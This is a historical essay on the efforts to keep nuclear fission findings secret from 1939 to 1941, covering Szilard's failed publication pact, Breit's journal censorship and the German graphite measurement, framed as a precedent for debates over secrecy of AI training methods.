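# Nuclear fission secrecy as a precedent for openness about AI training methods

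## What was there to keep secret about the atomic bomb?

Between 1939 and 1949, physicists and governments argued over whether to withhold the knowledge that splitting uranium atoms releases energy, share it with rivals, or place it under international control. People who argue about secrecy in artificial intelligence (AI) cite that decade because it is one of the best-studied cases of scientists trying to keep a powerful technology from a rival, but they draw opposite lessons from it. In the *lock down the labs* section of Situational Awareness (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner describes how the physicists Leo Szilard and Edward Teller pressed to keep fission research secret from the Nazis, and argues that AI laboratories should guard their secrets far more closely. The AI Futures Project, in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical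 AI as able as people across most tasks), notes that the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Judging either argument takes some idea of what there was to hide, and that takes a little physics.

### Fission and the chain reaction

An atom has a small, heavy nucleus of protons and neutrons, with light electrons around it. The number of protons determines the element, and uranium has 92. Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Nearly all natural uranium is uranium-238, with 146 neutrons. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, with 143.

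In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann fired neutrons at uranium and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy, among the products. Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Frisch named the process fission, a term from biology. The pieces together weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass turns into energy. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, give the yield as roughly 200 million electron volts per nucleus, compared with a few electron volts for the most energetic chemical reactions.

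That is still a tiny amount of energy in everyday terms, because a nucleus is so small. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that splitting a useful share of the nuclei in a lump of uranium means multiplying a single fission by a factor of more than 10²⁰ (a one followed by twenty zeros). A chain reaction can do this, because fission also releases neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If every fission leads to two more, the count passes 10²⁰ after 67 doublings.

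Whether the chain reaction continues depends on ν, the average number of neutrons released per fission, and p, the share of them that split another nucleus. On average, each fission causes k = ν × p further fissions. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, sustains itself if k is exactly 1, and grows if k is above 1. Many neutrons are lost because they escape through the surface, or because impurities or the uranium itself absorb them without fission, so ν has to be large enough to make up for these losses. To sustain the reaction, half the neutrons must split another nucleus if each fission releases two, but fewer than a third must do so if it releases 3.5.

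This is why the number of neutrons released per fission mattered so much in the spring of 1939. A group at Columbia University in New York estimated about two, which made a chain reaction look only barely possible, according to the historian Spencer Weart in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). A Paris team estimated between three and four, and its paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect. The true value is about 2.5. Szilard's attempt to stop publication that spring was largely an attempt to keep this number secret.

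Even with 2.5 neutrons per fission, a lump of natural uranium does not sustain a chain reaction. Fission releases fast neutrons, but slow ones are much better at splitting uranium-235. A moderator is a material that slows neutrons down. It must absorb very few of them, which rules out most substances. The serious candidates in 1940 were very pure graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare isotope of hydrogen. Uranium and a good moderator together make a reactor, in which the chain reaction runs under control. The Italian physicist Enrico Fermi and his team started the first one in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's short official history, stresses that such a reactor was still far from a weapon, because it could produce power but was much too big for a bomb.

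A bomb needs fissile material, and there were two ways to get it. One was to separate the rare uranium-235 from the common uranium-238. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so engineers had to sort them by a very small difference in weight. According to Gosling, a single mass spectrometer of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram. The other way was to use a reactor, where neutrons convert some of the uranium-238 into plutonium. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemists can separate the two chemically, which is far easier than separating isotopes.

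The US National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* explains that both routes were expensive and unproven. The Americans followed both at once. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route, on Ord's figures, and produced fewer bombs. Uranium-235 fuelled the Hiroshima bomb and plutonium fuelled the Nagasaki bomb.

### A list of discoveries

No single finding showed how to build any of this. Weart illustrates this with a partial list of the discoveries that led to the bomb, divided into those physicists published and those they did not.

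| Finding | Date | Who | Published or withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha particles or neutrons can make ordinary elements radioactive | 1934 | Joliot and Curie (France); Fermi (Italy) | Published |
| Neutrons can split uranium | December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann (Germany); Frisch (Denmark); Meitner (Sweden) | Published |
| Fission releases neutrons | March 1939 | Anderson, Fermi and Hanstein (US); Szilard and Zinn (US); Halban, Joliot and Kowarski (France) | Published |
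| Each fission releases two or three neutrons | March 1939 | The same American and French groups | Published |
| Uranium-235 is the isotope that fissions | March 1939 | Bohr and Wheeler (US) | Published |
| A self-sustaining reactor is possible, given a suitable moderator | June 1939 to February 1940 | Szilard (US); Halban, Joliot, Kowarski and Perrin (France); Heisenberg (Germany); several Soviet groups | Withheld |
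| Carbon is a suitable moderator | Spring 1940 | Anderson and Fermi (US) | Withheld |
| Reactors can produce plutonium, a second fissile material | Spring 1940 | Turner (US) | Withheld |
| Enough uranium-235 for a bomb can be isolated | Spring 1940 | Frisch and Peierls (UK) | Withheld |

Some of the dates are approximate. In his own narrative, Weart dates the publication of the French estimate of neutrons per fission to 22 April 1939, not March. Badash and colleagues place Niels Bohr's suggestion about uranium-235 in February 1939, but it remained a theoretical argument until a year later, when the physicist Alfred Nier separated enough of the isotope to test it. The last column is not fully reliable either. Ord reports that Soviet physicists published graphite's properties as a moderator in the American journal *Physical Review* in 1940, the same year the Columbia group withheld its own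 measurement. The foreign programmes that most needed this information seem not to have noticed it in print.

The published half of the list was enough to make the idea of a bomb familiar. Newspapers wrote about it, and Badash and colleagues call the possibility "common knowledge" in 1939. The withheld half added evidence that a bomb was practicable, but nobody had all of that evidence in the spring of 1940. Physicists in four countries had reached the idea of the reactor, while the uranium-235 result came from two refugees in Britain, who took it to the government in a secret memorandum.

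Even the whole list was not enough to build a bomb. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, which the US government released in August 1945, gives the three most pressing questions from early in the summer of 1940: whether a chain reaction could be made to go under any circumstances, whether anyone could separate uranium-235 on a large scale, and whether anyone could get enough moderators and other materials of sufficient purity. The first is mainly a question for physicists, while the other two are about factories and supplies.

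### Five kinds of secret

After the war many scientists objected to talk of "the atomic secret" because it implied that one piece of information separated countries with the bomb from countries without it. As the historian Alex Wellerstein summarises their case, the weapon rested on facts of nature that scientists in any nation could discover, given the proper resources. According to a Federation of American Scientists review of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, the physicist Hans Bethe held that the basic idea of the atomic bomb involved no secrets at all. They were largely right about the science, but their argument depends heavily on the условие "given the proper resources". A government might want to hide five things: that a bomb is feasible, the scientific principle, the design, the industrial process and tacit knowledge.

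One secret was that a bomb could be made. Ord describes this knowledge as a single bit of information and ranks it among the most important secrets of all. The newspaper stories of 1939 were about whether a bomb was conceivable. Governments still did not know whether building one would take years or decades, or how much it would cost. Ord compares their position to an auction in which every bidder pays, including the losers, because a government that spent too little would lose the money and get no weapon. This uncertainty made the American government hesitate. In May 1941 an expert committee told Washington that a bomb would certainly not be ready before 1945. That July the British MAUD Committee estimated that a bomb would take about two years and be small enough for existing aircraft, and Gosling credits its report with turning the American effort around. A state cannot use such a weapon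 without revealing that it is feasible, and after the bombing of Hiroshima the Soviet government immediately expanded its own project.

The scientists argued that anyone who asks the right question can discover a fact of nature. Plutonium fits that argument well. In May 1940 the Princeton physicist Louis Turner argued from theory that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element. He agreed to delay his paper, but German physicists had the same idea by July. The discovery of fission fits the argument less well, because it shows that a principle anyone can discover may still take a long time to find, even when nobody is hiding it. Fermi split uranium in his Rome laboratory in 1934 without recognising what he had done, and for four years some of the best physicists and chemists in the world studied the products and misread them.

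After the war, the American government chose to protect the bomb's design. The Smyth Report described isotope separation, reactors and the making of plutonium in general terms, but it left out implosion, which the plutonium bomb depended on. Ord judges that implosion was exceptionally difficult and probably would not have been ready in time without three particular experts, whereas the uranium bomb was fairly easy to design. Keeping the design secret therefore did much more to guard the plutonium route to a bomb than the uranium route.

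The idea behind an industrial process could be old and public while the plant was still too difficult or expensive to build. Gaseous diffusion, one of the methods for enriching uranium, relies on the well-known fact that lighter gas molecules pass through a porous barrier more readily than heavier ones. A working barrier was so hard to make that the Americans gave the method a lower priority for a time. The diffusion plant eventually took about a quarter of the Manhattan Project's budget, and by Ord's account 89 per cent of that was spent on building it.

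Tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people gain by practice, is the hardest kind to point to. Hahn, for example, had been a radiochemist since 1904, and he used a standard procedure to separate radium from barium in his work on uranium. When the substance that everyone took for radium behaved like barium, Hahn and Strassmann trusted their chemistry even though, as Badash and colleagues show, it contradicted all previous experience in nuclear physics. A rival could read the procedure in a journal but could not so easily acquire the confidence to believe the result. Explicit information can still matter. In his interview with D’Agostino (2021), which discusses the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs, Wellerstein allows that some of it has real value, though he also sees why one might doubt that thousands of small redactions do much to slow the spread of weapons.

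### Insight and grind

How much a secret is worth depends on what it saves the person who learns it. Ord places the work behind the bomb on a scale from "insight", the sudden progress that a few very talented people can make, to "grind", the steady progress that comes from large amounts of money and lower-skilled labour. Most of the spending was at the grind end. All the scientific work, theoretical and practical, made up about 8 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost, while construction made up roughly two thirds. At its peak in June 1944, the project employed a little over 125,000 people.

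Spending was just as uneven over time. The US government's first spending on uranium research, in February 1940, was $6,000. The programme spent about $15 million over the three years before September 1942 and about $1.8 billion over the next three, more than a hundred times as much. Much of the science in Weart's list dates from the earlier three years, or from the months before any government was funding the work.

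The science was a substantial part of the work. Ord warns that spending understates the difficulty of insight, because scientists were cheap to hire but very hard to find. He cites an estimate of 6,000 to 10,000 scientists in the whole American effort, and doubts that any country could have added many more of the first rank during the war, whatever it paid. An insight can also change how much grind is needed. Turner's unpublished idea pointed to the route that cost about a third as much as the other.

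Withholding a paper and guarding a factory protect different things. A rival who obtains the paper may avoid years of mistakes, but still has to find the ore and build and staff the plants. Without confidence that a bomb is possible, though, even a rival with money and labour to spare may never begin.

AI developers have their own list of things to guard. The training method is the combination of algorithms, data preparation, settings and engineering that a developer uses to produce a model. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. A developer may release a model's weights for anyone to download but keep the training method secret. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on these open-weight releases, finds no commonly adopted standards for when or how to make them. Compute means the chips and computing time that developers use to train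 or run models. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A rival can do this without seeing the weights or the method.

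## Why did Szilard's attempt to stop publication fail in 1939?

Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, more than five years before anyone knew that uranium could sustain one, and it worried him throughout that time. In *Reminiscences* (1968), he traced his fear to H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities.

In March 1934 Szilard began filing British patent applications. A patent normally makes an invention public in return for legal protection, so he assigned the one on chain reactions to the Admiralty, the only way he could see to keep it out of print. The authorities sealed it in 1936 and did not publish it until September 1949. Szilard gave secrecy as his motive, but Wellerstein told Katja Grace in 2014 (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*) that Szilard hoped military officials would read the patent and pay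 for research, and that he never expected it to stop the Germans. Szilard may well have wanted both secrecy and funding. But the patent could hide only his own ideas, and in 1934 many of those were wrong and had no experimental support.

In 1935 Szilard asked other physicists to withhold dangerous results as well. Weart describes a letter to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, in which Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share such results only among themselves. In the same letter he predicted that many people would think it too early to act until it was too late. The leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They suspected that he wanted money from the patent. They also believed that science depends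 on open criticism, so they considered secrecy harmful in itself.

### The spring of 1939

The discovery of fission supplied what Szilard's idea of a chain reaction had lacked. Szilard, by then living in the United States, heard the news in January 1939 and took his concern to the physicists at Columbia. Fermi, who had arrived there only weeks earlier, had also thought of a chain reaction but doubted that fission released enough neutrons. He answered the suggestion of secrecy with "Nuts!" As Szilard told the story, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent, and Isidor Rabi objected that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be cautious, Fermi by playing down a speculative danger and Szilard by assuming that the danger was real and preparing for it.

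The other person likely to look for the neutrons was Frédéric Joliot, who ran the nuclear chemistry laboratory at the Collège de France in Paris. Joliot (1937) had earlier offered Szilard the use of a high-voltage machine for an experiment. In late January a secretary at Columbia mistakenly opened a telegram from Joliot's colleague Hans Halban to another physicist. It read "Joliot's experiments secret". Szilard concluded that Joliot's group was already working on fission and keeping it secret. According to Weart, he misread the telegram, although he was right that the group had taken up fission.

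On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot, warning that fission might make a chain reaction possible and lead to bombs, which would be especially dangerous "in the hands of certain governments". He said that physicists in America were discussing whether to stop publication but had decided nothing, and that he would send a cable if they reached a decision. He called the letter "merely a precaution" and did not ask Joliot to withhold anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot. He mentioned that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, and asked for help for another Italian refugee, but did not mention secrecy.

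No cable came for eight weeks. Lew Kowarski, the third member of the Paris team, recalled that they assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and they "simply published". Their paper in *Nature* on 18 March reported that fission releases neutrons, but did not yet give the number per fission.

The Columbia groups had found the neutrons too. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Teller pressed Fermi to keep the work secret. Fermi regarded publication as basic to scientific morality, but after a long discussion he said this was a democracy and he would abide by the wish of the majority. In Weart's account, Fermi then arranged for the journal to delay the papers indefinitely, but Szilard remembered requesting the delay when the papers were submitted.

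Then they learned of the French paper, and Fermi thought there was no secret left to protect. Szilard replied that the number of neutrons per fission was still unpublished. He also argued that if Columbia kept withholding its results, Joliot would have to agree to secrecy, because Columbia would know his results but he would not know Columbia's. This assumed that Joliot needed Columbia's results, but he turned out not to. Fermi was unconvinced, and they left the decision to George Pegram, the senior physicist who administered the Columbia group.

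While Pegram hesitated, Szilard and his friends recruited other physicists and a journal editor. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré and a close friend of Halban's, cabled Paris to ask whether Joliot would delay his papers too. He also cabled the British physicist Patrick Blackett to ask for the cooperation of *Nature* and the Royal Society's *Proceedings*. Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian at Princeton, wrote to Paul Dirac in support. Blackett and John Cockcroft, another leading British physicist, promptly agreed to help. In the United States the organisers brought in a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, Maurice Goldhaber at the University of Illinois, and John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, whose office handled nearly every important American physics paper.

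Bohr, who was visiting the country, was harder to persuade. He doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion, and he thought it difficult if not impossible to keep really important results from military experts. He agreed anyway and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to publish nothing on fission without cabling him first, though he apparently did not mail it right away.

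Joliot, Halban and Kowarski replied around 5 April that Szilard's proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press on 24 February about related work in Washington. Szilard answered that the Washington work was harmless and asked again. Joliot cabled back that he had studied the question and thought they should publish now. On 7 April the team sent *Nature* its estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission, and the journal published it on 22 April.

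Pegram decided that secrecy was hopeless, and Szilard cabled Paris that the Columbia papers would go ahead. They appeared in mid-April, about a month after the physicists submitted them. By Szilard's account, a misunderstanding contributed to Pegram's decision. Rabi had discovered that Goldhaber, in Illinois, knew the Columbia results, and concluded that they had already spread. Szilard had told Goldhaber himself, in confidence.

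### What the scheme offered

Weisskopf proposed in his cable that physicists send papers to journals as usual, and that the journals hold them until it was certain that printing would do no harm. Meanwhile, the physicists would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Szilard had already proposed a closed circle of laboratories in 1935. The new plan added the journals, which would certify who had made a discovery first.

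This addressed two drawbacks of self-censorship, in which scientists agree among themselves to withhold results without being legally required to. A physicist who held back a paper would still get the credit eventually, and would still learn what the other laboratories were finding. Learning about other laboratories' findings mattered to the French. In an interview that the Atomic Heritage Foundation presents, one of them described their relations with Fermi as "a kind of collaboration by publication", in which each group took up the other's results. Exchanging manuscripts would have let that collaboration continue.

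The scheme did little for young physicists without a reputation, who could not wait for credit as established professors could. Szilard recognised this later, when he raised secrecy with the US government's new uranium committee. He wrote that nobody should ask physicists who had not yet made a name to give up publication without compensation, and suggested a special fund to supplement their salaries. Weart presumes that he was answering objections from younger men at Columbia. The committee remained almost inactive and left secrecy to the physicists.

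Weisskopf also didn't name anyone in his cable to decide when a paper had become safe to print. He was in effect asking Joliot to wait until people Joliot hardly knew stopped worrying.

### Why the French refused

Members of the Paris team later recalled several reasons for turning the proposal down, and they are not equally convincing.

Joliot believed strongly in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy in principle, but these views cannot have decided the matter. He told Szilard on 19 April that he certainly agreed with the principle of an agreement, and French physicists did withhold their fission research after war broke out in September.

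The French team also feared that others would publish first. They found it hard to believe that everyone would honour an unprecedented pact, especially one proposed, as far as they knew, by two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Szilard's position there was in fact marginal. He had a three-month guest appointment and paid for his experiments with borrowed money, according to the US Department of Energy's short biography *Leo Szilard*. Fermi, the famous physicist at Columbia, had written to Paris without mentioning secrecy. The French were right to be wary on that evidence, but they were wrong about the competition. They believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question, when only Columbia was running a similar experiment, and its papers were on hold. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have made the scheme more plausible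 to them.

The French also worried about funding. They expected industrial power from reactors long before any weapon, and they thought they would have trouble raising money to develop it if others published first. A manuscript held in a journal's files would protect their claim to a discovery but would not impress a possible backer. Weisskopf did not address this concern in his cable.

They also doubted that the secret would hold, because copies passing between laboratories in four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union. This was a fair doubt, since the scheme relied on every recipient's discretion, and by the summer of 1940 Germany had occupied two of the four countries. Still, a leaked copy would have reached fewer people than an article in *Nature*, and probably later, and even a delay was valuable with war approaching.

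The French added that German and Soviet scientists surely knew already how important chain reactions were. Many of them did, but knowing that chain reactions are important is different from having a measurement that suggests they are possible. The German response to the paper of 22 April, described below, is evidence that the measurement made a difference.

Finally, the team thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all. Fermi and Bohr thought so too, and they were correct about the bomb they were all imagining, a mass of many tons of natural uranium. Nobody, including Szilard, had yet seriously considered using uranium-235 or plutonium. Szilard argued that with so much still unknown, physicists should act as if the danger were real.

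The French mentioned only the leak to the American press in their first cable, which has led to two explanations of their refusal. The leak concerned work by Richard Roberts, a physicist in the Carnegie group, who had seen uranium emit neutrons for several seconds after fission. These delayed neutrons come from the radioactive fragments and are too few to sustain a chain reaction. The Paris and Columbia groups had found the neutrons that fission itself releases. A mid-March Science Service release confused the two kinds of neutrons and said the French result confirmed Roberts's. Weart thinks the French very likely saw this release and would have gathered from it that the Americans had beaten them and that the important facts were already getting out.

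Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, writes instead that Joliot refused "apparently" because of one letter in the *Physical Review*, sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement. The two versions may stem from the same episode, since Roberts's group also published a letter on delayed neutrons in that journal in 1939. Weart has the better evidence, because the French named Science Service in their cable and gave the date of its first report.

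Neither version explains the second cable, though. By then Szilard had told Joliot that Roberts's neutrons were harmless and that Roberts's group had promised to cooperate, and Joliot still chose to publish. In his letter of 19 April, Joliot wrote that his only reasons were that laboratories beyond those Szilard had warned were working on the question, and that journals and newspapers had already explained clearly what fission might mean for energy. He wrote that an agreement would be effective only if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the problem. The mistaken release may have made refusing easier, but even without it the French had enough reason to doubt that everyone else would keep quiet.

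### One refusal released the others

Joliot had identified a collective action problem. The physicists who feared a German bomb would all be safer if everyone withheld their results, but each had a reason to publish while others did. Wigner conceded this in his letter to Dirac, warning that American scientists might suffer if they alone followed the procedure.

A pact like this is fragile even when everyone means well. Suppose, for illustration, that six groups must all stay silent, and that each independently does so with probability 0.9. The probability that all six comply is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, so the secret gets out almost half the time. With twelve groups, the probability that all comply falls to about 0.28.

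In 1939, however, each group's decision about publishing depended on the other's, so it is wrong to assume independence. Fermi wanted to publish as soon as he heard about the first French paper, and Pegram and Szilard gave way after Joliot refused in his last cable. The French, in turn, were readier to publish when they doubted that the Americans would wait.

When each group watches the others, a pact can be more likely to hold than the simple calculation suggests. Suppose the first of the six groups complies with probability 0.9, and each of the rest, having seen the earlier ones comply, does so with probability 0.99. The chance that all six comply is then 0.9 × 0.99⁵, or about 0.86. But if one group refuses, the probability that the others comply drops towards zero, since they would be giving up priority to keep secret what a rival is about to publish.

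The organisers therefore needed to reassure the Paris group, which had the least confidence in the others. Instead, they had spent the week gathering support from people who were not about to publish the number. Blackett and Cockcroft could help with the British journals, but only Paris and Columbia were doing the experiment. A letter from Fermi in February asking Joliot to wait would probably have done more than all the British and American promises of early April, but Fermi never wrote one because he did not believe in the scheme.

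### What publication set off

The French estimate prompted physicists in at least two countries to approach their governments. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the authorities and began experimenting with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote independently to the War Office. Igor Kurchatov and others sent letters about uranium to the Soviet Academy of Sciences at about the same time, but Weart says only that news of the French work may have contributed to this. He concludes that Szilard's effort came "within an inch of success" and then failed disastrously.

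Saying that Szilard came within an inch of success seems to overstate how close he was. Even if Joliot had agreed on 5 April, his first paper was already in print, and other physicists could have gone on to count the neutrons from fission themselves. The experiment took ingenuity and a powerful source of radioactivity, so few laboratories could have done it quickly. Success would have meant a delay, but nobody can say how long.

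Publication also alerted Germany's enemies, including Thomson in Britain. Smyth records that Thomson gave the Americans the official MAUD report in October 1941, after its conclusions had reached them informally. This benefit doesn't count in favour of publishing, because under Szilard's scheme British laboratories would have received the French figure in manuscript. Unless a copy leaked, Thomson could have been warned without alerting Joos, Harteck and Groth.

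Katja Grace studied the episode in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI and wanted to know whether Szilard had really foreseen a danger and reduced it. MIRI's *New report*, which announced the study, lists her main conclusions and cautions that nobody had separately vetted them. She found that Szilard's patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor won the military's attention. She judged his other secrecy efforts more successful because they kept many sensitive results out of print and seem to have encouraged further secrecy, even though Joliot's publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. She concluded that Szilard probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. This may not have made much difference, she added, since the German programme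 ended up far behind the American one for unrelated reasons.

The spring campaign can account for very little of that slowing, because it directly delayed only two American papers, by about a month. Most of the effect must have come later, when American physicists withheld a measurement on graphite and Gregory Breit set up a committee to screen papers before publication. But Wellerstein told Grace that the failed campaign got physicists thinking concretely about secrecy and led to their first serious system of reviewing papers for security. He considers this more important than either Szilard's patent or the letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard arranged for Einstein to sign.

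Szilard had not given up. On 5 July 1939 he wrote to Joliot that he regretted the lack of a universally accepted policy, but that he thought the really dangerous questions had not yet come up. If they did, he wrote, it might still be possible to stop certain kinds of publication and establish "a sort of second line of defense".

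## What did the censorship that began in 1940 achieve?

Szilard began his second attempt at secrecy with his own work. In February 1940 he finished a paper of detailed calculations for a nuclear reactor and concluded that there was a strong possibility of making one work. He sent the paper to the *Physical Review* but asked the journal not to print it until further notice. In late April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked closely with Fermi, to hold back a doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons, although it was already in proof.

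Physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but Americans carried on almost as before. When the US government's uranium committee met at the end of April 1940, the only response Szilard got on secrecy came from an observer, Admiral Harold Bowen, who suggested that the physicists impose whatever censorship they felt they needed on themselves. As Weart describes, they had done so by that summer, while the United States was still neutral.

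### How the physicists came to agree

In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. It absorbed very few, which made graphite a promising moderator, and graphite was much easier to get than heavy water. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. Pegram, who had decided a year earlier that secrecy was hopeless, had second thoughts and asked Fermi to keep the result quiet, which he did.

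In late May Turner sent Szilard his paper on what is now called plutonium. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which implied that officials were already withholding papers. At that point this had at most been proposed, but Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay his paper.

Then, in its 15 June issue, the same journal printed a letter that nearly revealed Turner's idea. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley reported that uranium bombarded with neutrons produces element 93, now called neptunium. Neptunium decays into plutonium, so they had observed the first step in the process that Turner had predicted. According to Weart, they had not realized that their work on new elements had anything to do with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication.

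The letter showed a weakness in relying on private persuasion. Ernest Lawrence, the leading physicist at Berkeley, had probably heard about the 1939 campaign, and the journal's editor had joined it. The letter was still published because nobody who wrote or handled it recognised what it meant. Someone who understood the whole problem needed to read papers before publication.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already arranging this. Long conversations with Szilard and Wigner, whom he had known for years, had convinced him that secrecy mattered. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences and belonged to a division of its National Research Council, where he proposed censorship. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940, and Weart to around the beginning of June. The council set up a committee to control publication in every field of possible military interest and put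 Breit in charge of a subcommittee on uranium. He began writing to journal editors at once, on his own initiative.

Under Breit's plan, an editor who was unsure about a paper on fission sent him a copy. He usually circulated it by post to the rest of the subcommittee, then told the editor what they had decided. The members included Pegram, Wigner and Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the government's uranium committee. They approved harmless papers and kept others out of print, with sensitive ones going only to a limited number of people working on the subject. Breit also told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, as a book or in some other form, with each paper's original date and an acknowledgement of its author's public spirit. He had not yet done so when Smyth wrote his report in 1945, and Smyth hoped that the authors would get their credit after the war.

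The scheme was voluntary, and Smyth reports complete cooperation. The war explains much of this. Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier, but now felt that the country was in many respects "essentially on a war basis". The war had also stopped Joliot's group, whose refusal made the 1939 scheme fail, from publishing. An American who held back a result no longer risked seeing the group publish it in *Nature* a month later.

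Breit's plan was also better designed than Weisskopf's. In 1939 the organisers had to win over each laboratory separately, and a physicist they missed could publish without knowing about the pact. Breit worked through the journals, so a few cooperative editors could screen papers by authors who had never heard of him. The plan also specified who would decide whether a paper was safe to print. Breit made his request as a member of the National Academy, while the earlier one had come from a guest at Columbia.

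### Did the missing carbon figure mislead the Germans?

The strongest claim for the censorship is that it kept Fermi's carbon measurement from German physicists. They wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they switched to heavy water and never got enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the Second World War.

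That decision rested on an experiment by Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) includes a translation of their January 1941 report, which the Deutsches Museum's archive lists as Bothe and Jensen (1941), *Die Absorption thermischer Neutronen in Elektrografit*. Bothe and Jensen built a sphere 110 centimetres across from Siemens graphite, probably the purest carbon then made in large quantities. They put a neutron source at the centre and surrounded the sphere with water, which slowed escaping neutrons and sent some of them back in. By repeating the measurement with a layer of cadmium around the sphere to stop these returning neutrons, they could work out how quickly the number of returning neutrons fell towards the centre.

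This gave them the diffusion length L, a measure of how far slow neutrons spread through a material before it absorbs them. A nucleus's tendency to absorb neutrons, σₐ, then follows from

σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

where N is the number of carbon atoms in a given volume and σₛ is the tendency of carbon to scatter neutrons. Physicists give σₐ for carbon in millibarns, and a higher number means more absorption. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist in the German project, had estimated 3 millibarns, which implied a diffusion length of 61 centimetres. Bothe and Jensen measured 36. Because L is squared in the formula, their graphite was absorbing neutrons about three times as strongly as Heisenberg had assumed.

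They then tested whether impurities caused the extra absorption by burning 3.6 kilograms of the graphite and pressing the 3.3 grams of ash into a disc. If impurities were the cause, the disc should have absorbed about 25 per cent of the neutrons that reached it, but it absorbed about 7 per cent. They concluded that carbon itself was responsible, put its absorption at 7.5 millibarns, and judged that carbon could hardly serve as a moderator unless the uranium was enriched.

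They had missed the boron in the graphite. A boron atom is more than 200,000 times as likely as a carbon atom to absorb a slow neutron, so a few parts per million are enough to spoil graphite. Some of the boron escapes when the graphite burns. Wilhelm Hanle, at Göttingen, pointed this out in April 1941. He calculated that about nine boron atoms per million carbon atoms would account for the whole discrepancy, and his first tests indicated between two and ten. By March 1942 he had narrowed the range to between six and eight.

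The German measurement of carbon was wrong, but it is much less clear that Fermi's figure would have changed the course of the German project. Anderson and Fermi had measured 3.0 millibarns, the same number Heisenberg had already calculated from theory. Publishing it in the spring of 1940 would have confirmed what the Germans were then assuming. That June, Bothe was optimistic about carbon and wanted to build a test reactor with it at once. The American figure could have mattered only after January 1941, as a reason to doubt Bothe's result, and Hanle gave the Germans another reason to doubt it within three months.

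The German army knew about the boron when it decided against carbon. In February 1942 its reviewers wrote that a later examination had found a little boron in Bothe's graphite, so carbon's true absorption was probably lower than he had reported. They rejected carbon anyway, because they thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make.

Park and colleagues argue that the reviewers were right about the graphite Germany had. Using modern data, they calculate that the Siemens material, boron included, absorbed about 7.7 millibarns, just under the 7.8 that a German calculation of 1940 had set as the limit for any multiplication of neutrons. The American graphites contained less boron from the start, and even they were barely good enough. In February 1941 Szilard himself wrote that heavy water or beryllium looked more promising. Graphite became workable because of an unusually pure petroleum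 coke from Pennsylvania. In May 1942 a test pile of graphite made from this coke reached a k of 0.995, just short of the 1 that a self-sustaining reaction needs. The government then took over the production capacity of the National Carbon company, which ran its furnaces hotter and for longer and had its workers' clothes washed in boron-free soap. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of every kind of coke.

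Fermi's figure was also partly luck. Park and colleagues think that errors in his method made ordinary commercial graphite seem to absorb fewer neutrons than it did. When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9 millibarns, while the modern value for pure carbon is about 3.2.

This argument is strong for the graphite that German firms were selling, but weaker for the graphite they might have made if German physicists had been sure that pure carbon would work. In March 1940 Georg Joos reported that carbon made from sugar had less than one part per million of boron, and proposed having a few kilograms produced for tests. A measurement from Fermi would have been a good argument for producing more. Still, the Americans wanted 250 tons of graphite for their first reactor, far more than the amount Joos proposed.

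### Why Germany did not build a bomb

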